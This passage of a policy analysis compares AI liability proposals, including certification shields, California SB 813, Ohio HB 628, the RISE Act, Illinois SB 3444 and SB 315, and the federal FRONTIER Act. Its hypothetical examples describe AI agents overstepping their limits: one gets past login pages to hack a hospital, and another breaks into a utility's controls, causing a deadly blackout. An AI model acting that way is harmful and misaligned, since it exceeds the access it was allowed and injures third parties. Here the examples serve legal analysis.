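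Ball's best argument is probably about uncertainty. Without legislation, judges and jurors with no special expertise would write the first real safety standards for AI, based on whatever cases happened to reach them. Ball thinks one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball expects that if a business had hurt someone with Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, even if it had little to do with the harm.

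Published standards are easier to plan around than verdicts. But courts can already take a good standard into account, as the Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, argued in opposing SB 813. Victims also shouldn't lose their rights because a certifier wrote a bad standard. Ball's exceptions would bring back some of the uncertainty of verdicts, since juries would have to decide when carelessness amounts to gross negligence.

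Ball suggests two weaker designs for legislators who find the full shield too generous. One would apply only to smaller accidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the developer would get a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Developers would therefore still face the threat of lawsuits over large accidents, which are too rare for a certifier to learn much from. But the hospital's $10 million loss would fall under the limit, so victims of ordinary accidents would give up the most. Somebody would also have to estimate the damage before a lawsuit could start, and Ball suggests that the statute name a neutral party to do it.

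The other design replaces the whole shield with a rebuttable presumption. California's bill took this form for eight months. Ball concedes that some developers might not join under this design. A weak presumption gives a developer little in return for a year of audits.

### How California's bill lost its shield

The March 2025 version of SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, made certification an affirmative defense. This shield was much broader than Ball's. It covered a system's own conduct as well as misuse, and it protected anyone a victim might sue, including businesses that used the certified system.

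The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't recover damages from the company or the developer. The staff warned that businesses would have a reason not to examine certified systems too closely, because the one exception was for intentional misconduct, and only knowledge of a danger could help to prove that.

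In its analysis, the committee was just as critical of how certifiers would be overseen. The attorney general would have to approve at least one certifier, couldn't change an applicant's plan, and would have no set test for whether an applicant was independent of the AI industry. Each certifier would audit its own board and funding every year to check its independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, estimated that only a handful of organizations had the expertise to qualify and named itself as one. Fathom is a nonprofit that says it takes no donations from AI companies, but as a certifier it would presumably charge them fees.

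The analysis also contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for safety, while SB 813 would set a maximum, because a developer would have little reason to do more than its certificate required.

Consumer advocates and industry groups, which rarely agree, both opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys and groups that advocate for consumers and children objected to the liability shield. They gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane, in which case the drone's certified developer would owe nothing. Industry groups objected even though the bill offered near-total immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that it left terms such as "heightened care" undefined, gave a technical job to the attorney general and shut industry out of the certifying bodies. TechNet,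 a technology trade group, preferred established standards organizations.

At the hearing on April 29, 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The amended bill no longer protected other businesses, and a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence the court found contrary to it. The hospital's test logs would probably have been enough. The committee then approved the bill 10–0.

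The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the next version removed the presumption. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) dates that version to January 5, 2026, eight months before the bill became law. The analysis includes a cost estimate that mentions the presumption, but it describes the older text. The January version also renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and had a new state commission approve them. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it offered near-total immunity, now objected that it "lacks clear incentives."

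In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a clause that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm from AI. Later amendments dropped the commission and gave its work to an existing agency. They also narrowed the definition of an audit, from checking whether a system meets the safety requirements in state law to checking a company's internal controls.

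Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for IVOs. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and an audit has about the same value in court as it would without the law. A developer might still want an IVO's approval to reassure customers. Ball predicts that a good reputation will matter a great deal to companies selling AI to large businesses.

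By July 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers and consumer groups were no longer registered as opponents, but TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce still were. The Senate approved the final version, which had no liability shield, 37–0. Supporters of the bargain usually argue that legislators need a shield to get safety practices through. This vote doesn't show that a mandate could pass without one, because the law requires nothing of developers. A bill that the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026 is better evidence. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors every year, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

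### Ohio keeps a presumption

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would have the attorney general license IVOs and would give developers of certified systems, and businesses that use them, a presumption "against liability." This presumption would also apply to strict liability claims, where a presumption of reasonable care would not help because care is irrelevant.

The presumption is also hard to overcome. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence that the defendant committed one of the listed acts and that this caused the injury. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the certifier, hiding newly identified risks from it, breaking promises made to it, and ignoring its orders to fix a problem, but not ordinary carelessness.

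If the developer's test logs showed the agent getting past login pages and nobody followed up, the hospital could argue that the developer had hidden a risk from its certifier. The developer would reply that nobody had read the logs, so nobody had identified the risk. A good certifier could prevent this defense by making every client promise to investigate failed tests. A developer that broke the promise would lose its protection once its internal documents came out in a lawsuit. The bill could encourage precautions that a certifier can't verify during an audit, if certifiers ask for the right promises and plaintiffs can meet the high standard of proof.

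Ohio also limits the shield to what the certifier examined. A license lists the risks that an IVO may assess, and the presumption covers only injuries from those risks. A certificate covering biological weapons risk wouldn't help a developer whose agent had hacked a hospital. The Supreme Court similarly protects a pesticide label only where the agency reviewed its claims.

The bill was still in its introduced form in August 2026. It will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of the year.

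Virginia and Connecticut have been more cautious. In April 2026, Virginia's governor signed a law that requires a legislative commission to study IVOs but gives developers no protection. It passed 84–14 and 40–0, according to Fathom (2026). In May, Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot program with up to five IVOs. The state's consumer protection department will run the pilot, and the University of Connecticut will evaluate it and recommend whether to make it permanent. Fathom writes that certified companies will get "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. If that means only that a jury may consider the certificate, it adds little to existing law.

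| Measure | What a certificate does in court | What overcomes it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Blocks claims over misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Academic proposal |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Blocks claims for injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct | Dropped after the April 2025 hearing |
| SB 813, after the hearing | Creates a presumption of reasonable care | Contrary evidence | Dropped January 5, 2026 |
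| SB 813, final | Counts as evidence | Other evidence | Signed September 9, 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Creates a presumption against liability | Clear and convincing proof of listed misconduct | Introduced |
| Connecticut pilot | Gives "evidentiary support" | Depends on what that means | Passed the legislature in May 2026 |
| Virginia law | Nothing | Not applicable | Study ordered in April 2026 |

### Lenient certifiers and who pays them

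A developer that only wants the liability shield will look for the certifier with the weakest requirements, and certifiers that need clients have a reason to weaken theirs. Nobody has measured whether this happens with AI, because the AI certification business barely exists. Several trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter about a related California bill.

California's final law lets an IVO charge the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An earlier 2026 draft barred any "financial" dependence on that company, but legislators later removed that word. Banning result-based fees helps, but a developer that fails an assessment can still hire a more lenient IVO the next year.

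An experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013 provides good evidence about this problem from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. The researchers found that these auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

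An AI certification law could copy most of this. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that government money or a shared fund pay for independent evaluators. Ball mainly suggests rules against personal conflicts of interest, such as making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry. Those rules would be useful, but a certifier whose staff own no AI stock would still depend on its clients' fees. Randomly assigning certifiers to developers would conflict with Ball's plan, because certifiers can compete only if developers choose among them.

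### Standards and models that change

A certificate can also become worthless if the standard behind it is outdated. The 2025 versions of SB 813 let the attorney general revoke a certifier's approval when new technology made its methods obsolete. But several groups questioned whether the office had the resources and technical expertise for its new duties, according to the Senate committee's analysis.

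Ohio's bill would let certifiers change their standards immediately by notifying the attorney general, who then has six months to object. This suits a field where methods improve quickly, but it also means a certifier could loosen its rules for six months before anyone stopped it. If the attorney general did object, the certifier would decide whether to reassess the systems it had approved under its old plan. Competition may not keep standards current, since the first certifier to add a demanding new test risks losing clients to those that don't.

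A model can change after it is certified, so even a certification based on a current standard may no longer describe it. Ohio's bill requires IVOs to specify which changes a developer must report, including changes from fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model. A developer that conceals a change it must report can lose the presumption, but the injured person has to prove that the developer concealed it and that the concealment caused the harm. Someone who changes an open-weight model may have no contact with the developer or certifier.

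Ball would avoid constant recertification by having certifiers approve the company as a whole. The California committee instead had McNerney clarify that certifiers would approve specific systems. A certificate for one system goes out of date with the next significant update, but a company-wide certificate could protect a new model that nobody outside the company has tested. A company-wide certificate might still work if it required outside tests before each major release, but it would lose much of its convenience.

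### Would a government revoke everyone's protection?

To discourage lenient certification, Ball would have all of a certifier's clients lose their liability shields if the certifier loses its license for carelessness. This should lead developers to avoid certifiers known to be lenient.

This threat could be too weak, judging by the numbers in the earlier example. Suppose a strict certifier can verify both precautions, which together cost $35 million, while a lenient one requires only the $20 million precaution. Five developers with $10 billion each choose the lenient certifier and release one model a year. Each model has a 0.6 percent chance of causing an accident, so there is about a 3 percent chance that at least one of the five does. If the government responds by removing everyone's shield for a year, each developer loses the $45 million the shield would have saved it. The threat therefore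 costs each developer about $1.3 million a year on average, while choosing the lenient certifier saves it $15 million.

Revocation would be far more effective if it also removed protection for the accident that led to it. A developer that met only the cheaper requirement would expect to pay $60 million in damages, assuming that liability is strict and the government always revokes. Spending another $15 million on the second precaution would cut expected damages to $30 million, so the developer would take it. Ball's outline doesn't settle whether revocation would remove protection for that accident. Under Ohio's bill, as under the 2025 versions of California's, protection depends on the system's status when the injury happened, so later revocation wouldn't remove it.

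Officials might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's license. If Fathom is right that only a handful of organizations could qualify as certifiers, revoking one license could immediately expose a large share of the industry to lawsuits. The remaining certifiers might not have enough staff to take on the affected companies, which would lobby hard against the decision.

Accounting offers a discouraging precedent. In 2002 a federal jury convicted Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron, of obstructing justice, and the firm collapsed. That left four large firms to audit most of America's biggest companies. Three years later KPMG, one of the four, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors accepted a $456 million settlement instead of putting the firm on trial, and many observers thought they did so because losing another large auditor would be too damaging.

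Ohio's bill is meant to remove this discretion by requiring the attorney general to revoke a certifier's license if a system it approved causes a material harm of the kind the certifier was supposed to prevent. But another section allows the attorney general to let the certifier fix the problem first when the public interest requires it. With few certifiers available, that requirement would be easy to meet.

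A penalty smaller than revocation would be a more believable threat. A legislature could fine a careless certifier, stop it from taking new clients or make it pay part of the damages when a system it should have rejected hurts someone. The certifier would then have its own money at stake, much like an insurer, and officials wouldn't have to punish developers that had followed the rules. California's final law also makes revocation easier to use, because an IVO's clients would lose only a seal of approval.

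## Bills that offer protection for publishing safety information

Two other recent bills would let a developer get a liability shield without hiring a certifier. The developer would have to publish information about its AI systems and how it manages their risks, but no outsider would have to check that information. Publishing is much cheaper than certification, so these bills would improve safety only if other people made good use of the documents, or if having to publish them changed how developers behave.

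### The RISE Act

In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. The bill would apply when licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use AI in their work. If a doctor relied on an AI tool's mistaken answer and a patient got hurt, the patient couldn't sue the tool's developer if the developer had published the required documents and hadn't been reckless. The immunity would override state law.

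The bill defines an error as either a false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, or a product's failure to perform a claimed function. The immunity therefore covers foreseeable mistakes, for which a developer might otherwise be liable under negligence law. "Developer" includes any company that sells the product under its own brand, so a startup that rebrands another company's model could qualify. It might struggle to describe the model's training, however, because it wasn't involved.

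The developer has to publish two documents before release and keep them current. The model card describes the sources of the training data, how the developer tested the product, how well it performed, and its limitations and safeguards. It must be at least as rigorous as the cards of industry peers, so a poor card would do if everyone else's were poor too. (Judge Hand rejected a similar argument from the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.)

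The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question and users normally can't see, and the developer's guidance for the people who rate the model's answers during training. Companies rarely publish that guidance, but it could be useful. For example, if raters had to reward confident answers, a doctor who read the guidance would know to be wary of the tool's confidence. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and suitable uses.

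Professionals would keep their existing duty to check the AI's work and stand behind their advice, according to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025). The bill's operative sections don't create or change that duty, so it would still come from ordinary malpractice law. But the documents could make malpractice claims easier to prove. For example, a doctor who used a tool on children despite a warning in its model card would struggle to defend that choice in court. VentureBeat expects professional associations to examine how the documents fit with existing standards of care.

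There is a good argument for putting this responsibility on professionals. A doctor, unlike the developer, can compare the AI's answer with the patient. Professionals also choose which tools to buy, and will look for reliable ones if they have to pay for the mistakes. Drug law already works partly this way, because a manufacturer can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. But that rule only limits claims about warnings, whereas the RISE Act would also block claims that the developer designed its product badly.

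Developer immunity can leave a victim without compensation when a careful professional couldn't have caught the AI's mistake. Suppose an AI tool misses a tumor because its developer skipped an inexpensive test, and the tumor is too faint for a competent doctor to see on the scan. The doctor wasn't negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient gets no compensation. Such cases should become more common as AI gets better at work that professionals can't check.

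The immunity also depends on who used the product, not on who was hurt. If an engineer used AI to design a bridge and it collapsed, the drivers on it could lose their claims against the developer, even though they never hired the engineer. Because the bill refers to "civil liability" in general rather than to torts, a developer might argue that the immunity even blocks a suit under a contract in which it had promised to cover a hospital's losses. If that argument succeeded, hospitals would lose a good way to make developers share the cost of mistakes.

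The immunity would not cover reckless or willful misconduct, fraud, or knowing misrepresentation. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new way that the product fails. If it misses the deadline and the delay causes harm, it can be sued for that harm. But it only has to describe the failure, so it could announce that its tool misreads children's scans, leave the flaw in place, and remain immune unless a court found that reckless. The deadline also gives developers a reason not to look hard for failures, since the 30 days to report one start only when they discover it.

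The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists no activity since. The bill will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, would have protected developers from lawsuits over much larger harms. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs.

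The shield applies to "critical harms," which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm. The harm must also either involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or result from the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

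The protocol must summarize how the developer tests for these dangers, which results would count as a warning, what safeguards it uses, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it will watch for harm after release. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of this. For example, the developer must disclose whether outsiders will help assess the risks, but could answer no. The transparency report identifies the model, summarizes the test results, and describes what the developer did about any risks it found.

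The developer could redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information, and wouldn't have to explain why. It could skip them for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety rules for general-purpose AI, or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement would have to let the agency test the developer's models and publish information about the ones already released. It wouldn't have to let the agency stop a release. These alternatives are loosely drafted and, read literally, might protect even a reckless developer, because meeting either one counts as complying with the whole subsection, including its recklessness condition. A court would probably resist that reading.

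### Two hundred deaths under SB 3444

Suppose a developer publishes a sound protocol, promising to review every failed safety test before release. In one test, an AI agent gets into an electric utility's control software. The employee reviewing the failure is behind schedule, skims the first page of the log and marks it as a glitch. The developer publishes its transparency report and releases the model. Months later, a factory tells an agent running on the model to reduce the factory's electricity bill. The agent breaks into the utility's controls and causes a blackout during a heat wave, and 200 people die.

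Under ordinary negligence law, the families would argue that a reasonable reviewer would have read the whole log, and that a simple restriction would have stopped the agent. If they proved both claims and juries valued each death at $5 million, the developer would owe $1 billion. Under SB 3444 it would probably owe nothing, because the reviewer was careless but didn't know about the danger.

What the developer would owe in millions of dollars, leaving out punitive damages and assuming that the blackout does no other harm:

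| Deaths | What the families can prove | Negligence law | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Carelessness | 450 | 450 |
| 200 | No carelessness | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | Carelessness | 1,000 | 0 |
| 200 | Carelessness, and the developer never published a protocol | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 | Recklessness | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The bill requires that a developer "adhered to" its protocol before release, so the families' best reply is that skimming a page isn't the review the protocol promised. The developer would answer that it had promised a review, but not a thorough one. Its defense would be much weaker if it had promised that two engineers would read every log in full. The bill therefore rewards vague promises, and a developer's lawyers would tell it to make as few precise ones as possible.

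A developer's promises about what it will do after release have even less effect on its protection. The protocol has to describe how the developer will monitor a model that it runs, but the shield requires the developer to follow the protocol only "prior to the release." A developer could carelessly fail to follow its own monitoring plan and still be protected.

One strange feature of the bill is that the developer can owe less when more people die. If 99 people die, their families can sue for negligence, but if a hundredth victim dies a week later, they may all lose their claims. The same applies to property. Thirty hospitals that each lost $10 million to a runaway agent could sue the developer, but a hundred might not be able to. The bill doesn't specify whether separate break-ins count together. One of Ball's weaker designs does the opposite, shielding developers only from claims over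 smaller accidents. The nuclear law does limit liability for the largest accidents, but only after the industry has paid victims billions of dollars.

Lawsuits do little to deter accidents that no company could pay for, such as one that costs $1 trillion, but the shield starts at $1 billion. In May 2026 investors were reportedly about to value Anthropic at $900 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* A company worth that much could pay for the blackout many times over, so the threat of a lawsuit should affect how carefully it reviews its tests.

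A shield in Illinois alone would weaken that threat only a little, because the state has about 4 percent of the country's population and courts usually apply the law of the state where people got hurt. As with Michigan's immunity for drug manufacturers, local victims would lose more than developers gained, unless other states copied the law.

### How the shield lost its supporters

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, which Cunningham described as "an initiative of OpenAI," according to Transformer. PPC Land (2026) reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI argued that inconsistent state rules would create friction and do little for safety, but that state laws can work if they lead toward a national system. A spokesperson added that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting AI to people and businesses. Consistent disclosure rules don't need a liability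 shield, though. The better argument for a shield is that developers might otherwise withhold useful products for fear of ruinous lawsuits.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its state government relations, said that a transparency law shouldn't give companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). This somewhat overstates the bill's protection, since reckless developers would still be liable. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reports that Anthropic also worked behind the scenes to change or kill the bill.

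Weil told Munis that the bill offered nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he had argued that an AI product's price doesn't reflect the risk to people who neither make it nor buy it. Liability makes the developer bear some of that risk, and SB 3444 would have removed that liability for the worst harms. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that a company's state of mind typically doesn't affect its liability for highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Recklessness is easier to prove, but the families in the blackout example still couldn't prove it.

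Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, cited a poll in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described the question, it didn't mention that companies would have to publish anything in return. The poll is therefore better evidence of opinion about immunity in general than about this bill.

In April, Cunningham wrote to Politico that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. OpenAI disavowed the shield in May. Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company had backed SB 3444 because it would help to coordinate safety rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the shield for support. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill, because the shield was a developer's only reason to comply. The bill required developers to publish a protocol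 only as a condition of the shield, and set no penalty for not having one.

SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the bill's official history (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### What Illinois passed instead

Illinois enacted a mandate without a liability shield. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

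*Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in the months of negotiation that produced the bill, and both supported it. Munis reports that Anthropic had earlier backed SB 3261, which would also have made developers liable for serious harm to children. The negotiated law contains neither that liability nor OpenAI's shield.

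SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, including after release. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and they can't punish employees who report a danger. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

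The auditor can see unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. TechNet complained that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards.

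*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports a different limitation, raised by Wisor, who helped shape the law. A developer could follow its framework fully, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model, because the auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is safe enough.

SB 315 leaves existing liability law unchanged. People can't sue a developer just for violating the Act, but they keep every right to sue that they had before. In the blackout example, the families could still sue for negligence, and an audit report criticizing the company's rushed reviews would help their case. Illinois courts also generally treat a violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence.

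Those lawsuits would matter much more to the developer than the Act's own penalties. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the safety and reporting rules, and these are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A state agency can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required statement of its ownership and contact details, or for leaving false information in it. A developer wouldn't take the uncheckable $15 million precaution from the earlier worked example just to avoid a $1 million fine, but it might well do so to avoid a $1 billion verdict.

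Illinois passed this mandate without offering a shield, but in New York, according to Transformer, legislators had removed an audit requirement from a similar bill because of industry opposition.

### What disclosure buys

Published documents are most useful to people who can act on them. A hospital can avoid using a tool for work that its model card warns against. A regulator can compare developers and notice when one of them weakens its safeguards. After an accident, a plaintiff can argue that the developer didn't do what it had promised, which is often easier to show than what a reasonable company would have done. An attorney general can sue over a promise that turns out to be false.

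But a document can be honest and complete and still describe inadequate precautions. In the worked example, a developer with $10 billion and full liability spent $35 million on two precautions, which left a 0.3 percent chance of a $10 billion accident. If it could instead get immunity by spending $1 million to publish an honest protocol that included neither precaution, it would save a net $64 million in precautions and expected liability. The chance of an accident would rise to 1 percent, compared with 0.6 percent under the shield that required the checkable precaution.

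An exception for recklessness might not help much. Each precaution in the example prevents only about twice as much expected harm as it costs, so skipping it is careless but probably not reckless.

Embarrassment could help more, because customers, journalists and the developer's own employees would notice if the developer admitted in its protocol to taking no precautions. They would find it harder to spot weak precautions described in reassuring language, especially if the developer had redacted the details. Without an audit, they also couldn't tell whether the developer was following its protocol.

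SB 3444 would have required even less in exchange for immunity than it seems, because a developer that complied with a similar law in another state would have counted as complying with it. California had already required the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, so they might have received immunity in Illinois for documents they already had to produce. The RISE Act would at least give the public new information, such as the instructions developers give to the people who rate their models' answers. Congress could also simply require developers to publish those instructions, as California, New York and Illinois have done with safety frameworks.

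## Federal AI bills: overriding state law, adding liability and rewarding reports

The RISE Act would explicitly give developers immunity. But a federal bill can protect them without mentioning immunity or lawsuits, because a preemption clause that stops states from regulating AI may also stop state courts from awarding damages. Whether it does depends on the wording of that clause and of the bill's savings clause, which lists the state laws that survive.

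### How a ban on state rules can reach a lawsuit

Congress often bars states from imposing their own "requirements" on a product. The Supreme Court usually reads that word to include tort duties, as it did in *Riegel*, a case about a Medtronic balloon catheter.

A slightly different phrase can produce the opposite result. In 1995 Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's manufacturer for not fitting a propeller guard. Federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from the federal rules. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously let the suit go ahead. It reasoned that "a law or regulation" most naturally means statutes and regulations, not the duties that judges enforce in tort cases. The boat law also had a savings clause preserving liability under state law.

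A savings clause helps victims but doesn't always preserve their right to sue. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had no airbag, and sued. The federal car safety law had a savings clause stating that meeting a federal standard didn't exempt anyone from tort liability. The Supreme Court still blocked the suit 5–4 in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, and a verdict for Geier would have taken that choice away.

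### From a ten-year moratorium to no preemption

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Eleven months later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower one. Their draft Great American AI Act would have made large developers publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) every six months. In return, for three years states could not have enforced any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

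The draft exempted general laws and laws about how people use AI after its release. It would mainly have suspended the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded. Most tort suits would probably have survived, because negligence law doesn't specifically regulate AI and because the draft, as the Forum describes it, displaced a "law or regulation," the phrase from the boat case. But development and use are hard to separate. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, while one that required changes to a chatbot's training might not have.

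Safety advocates disliked the trade. One group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption of state law made it worse than no bill.

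Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with two cosponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this took seven weeks, which is very fast for Congress. The bill, numbered H.R. 9925 according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), displaced state rules on only three subjects. By December, Trahan had released a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place.

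### What the July FRONTIER Act would leave for victims

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention tort law. It bars states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. Because of the words "other requirement", developers could argue, as Medtronic did successfully, that state tort duties are also requirements.

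In the earlier example of the blackout that killed 200 people, the families mainly claim that the developer carelessly reviewed a failed safety test and left out a simple restriction. That claim doesn't involve disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, so it should survive. If the families also argue that the developer should have told the utility about the failed test, the developer could reply that this duty would be a state requirement to disclose test results about catastrophic risk, which the bill forbids.

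The families would point to the savings clause, which protects "generally applicable" laws that don't target AI developers. Negligence law applies to everybody, so they would probably win. But the developer's lawyers would respond that another part of the clause lists consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy law, but not tort law. Adding a sentence that preserves tort claims would prevent most of this argument.

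Keeping those claims matters because a developer could meet the bill's safety standard and still be negligent. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. In the worked example, a model that is worth $200 million to society and causes $100 million of expected harm without precautions would meet this standard, even though two precautions costing $35 million would prevent $70 million of that harm. A court could find that developer negligent, because negligence depends on whether a further precaution was worth taking.

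The IVO could still recommend the precautions. The developer would have to explain within 14 days what it had done or planned to do about them, and publish a redacted copy of the report. But the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to follow those recommendations. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend it, and a developer that ignored the order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

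Penalties for breaking the ordinary safety rules are up to $1 million a day for each violation, far higher than in Illinois. If a developer promised in its published plan to take the $15 million uncheckable precaution and then skipped it for 30 days, it could owe $30 million. That would be enough to make it keep the promise if it thought its chance of getting caught was above 50 percent. The penalty wouldn't affect a developer that never made the promise.

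The bill does create one explicit liability shield, for the IVOs. A licensed IVO couldn't be sued over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and couldn't demand documents until the judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss. The shield closely resembles the one the PREP Act gives makers of pandemic vaccines, and the bill borrows that law's definition of willful misconduct.

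A reasonable argument for this shield is that an auditing firm with modest assets might refuse to assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt it. The bill also gives IVOs another reason to be careful, because an IVO loses its license if a model it verified turns out to be unacceptably risky. It can keep the license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make, which gives it an incentive to criticize its client. As with the certification bills, however, officials may hesitate to revoke a license when only a few firms can do the work.

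States could also lose the power to enforce their own disclosure rules before the federal ones begin. The bill sets no later date for preemption, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would have up to a year to publish their safety plans, and IVO assessments might start later still. This would be less of a problem if "new" obligations are only those that states adopt after the federal law passes. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, describes it as overriding new state laws, but a developer could argue that "new" also covers anything beyond what federal law requires.

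### Five proposals compared

| Proposal | Safety duties | State law displaced | Effect on tort suits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Published safety plan, incident reports, IVO review every six months | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Probably little | Draft, replaced in part by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Similar, plus yearly compliance audits and federal power to suspend models | New duties on risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting | Most survive, but some claims about warnings are open to dispute | Introduced July 23 and since revised by Trahan |
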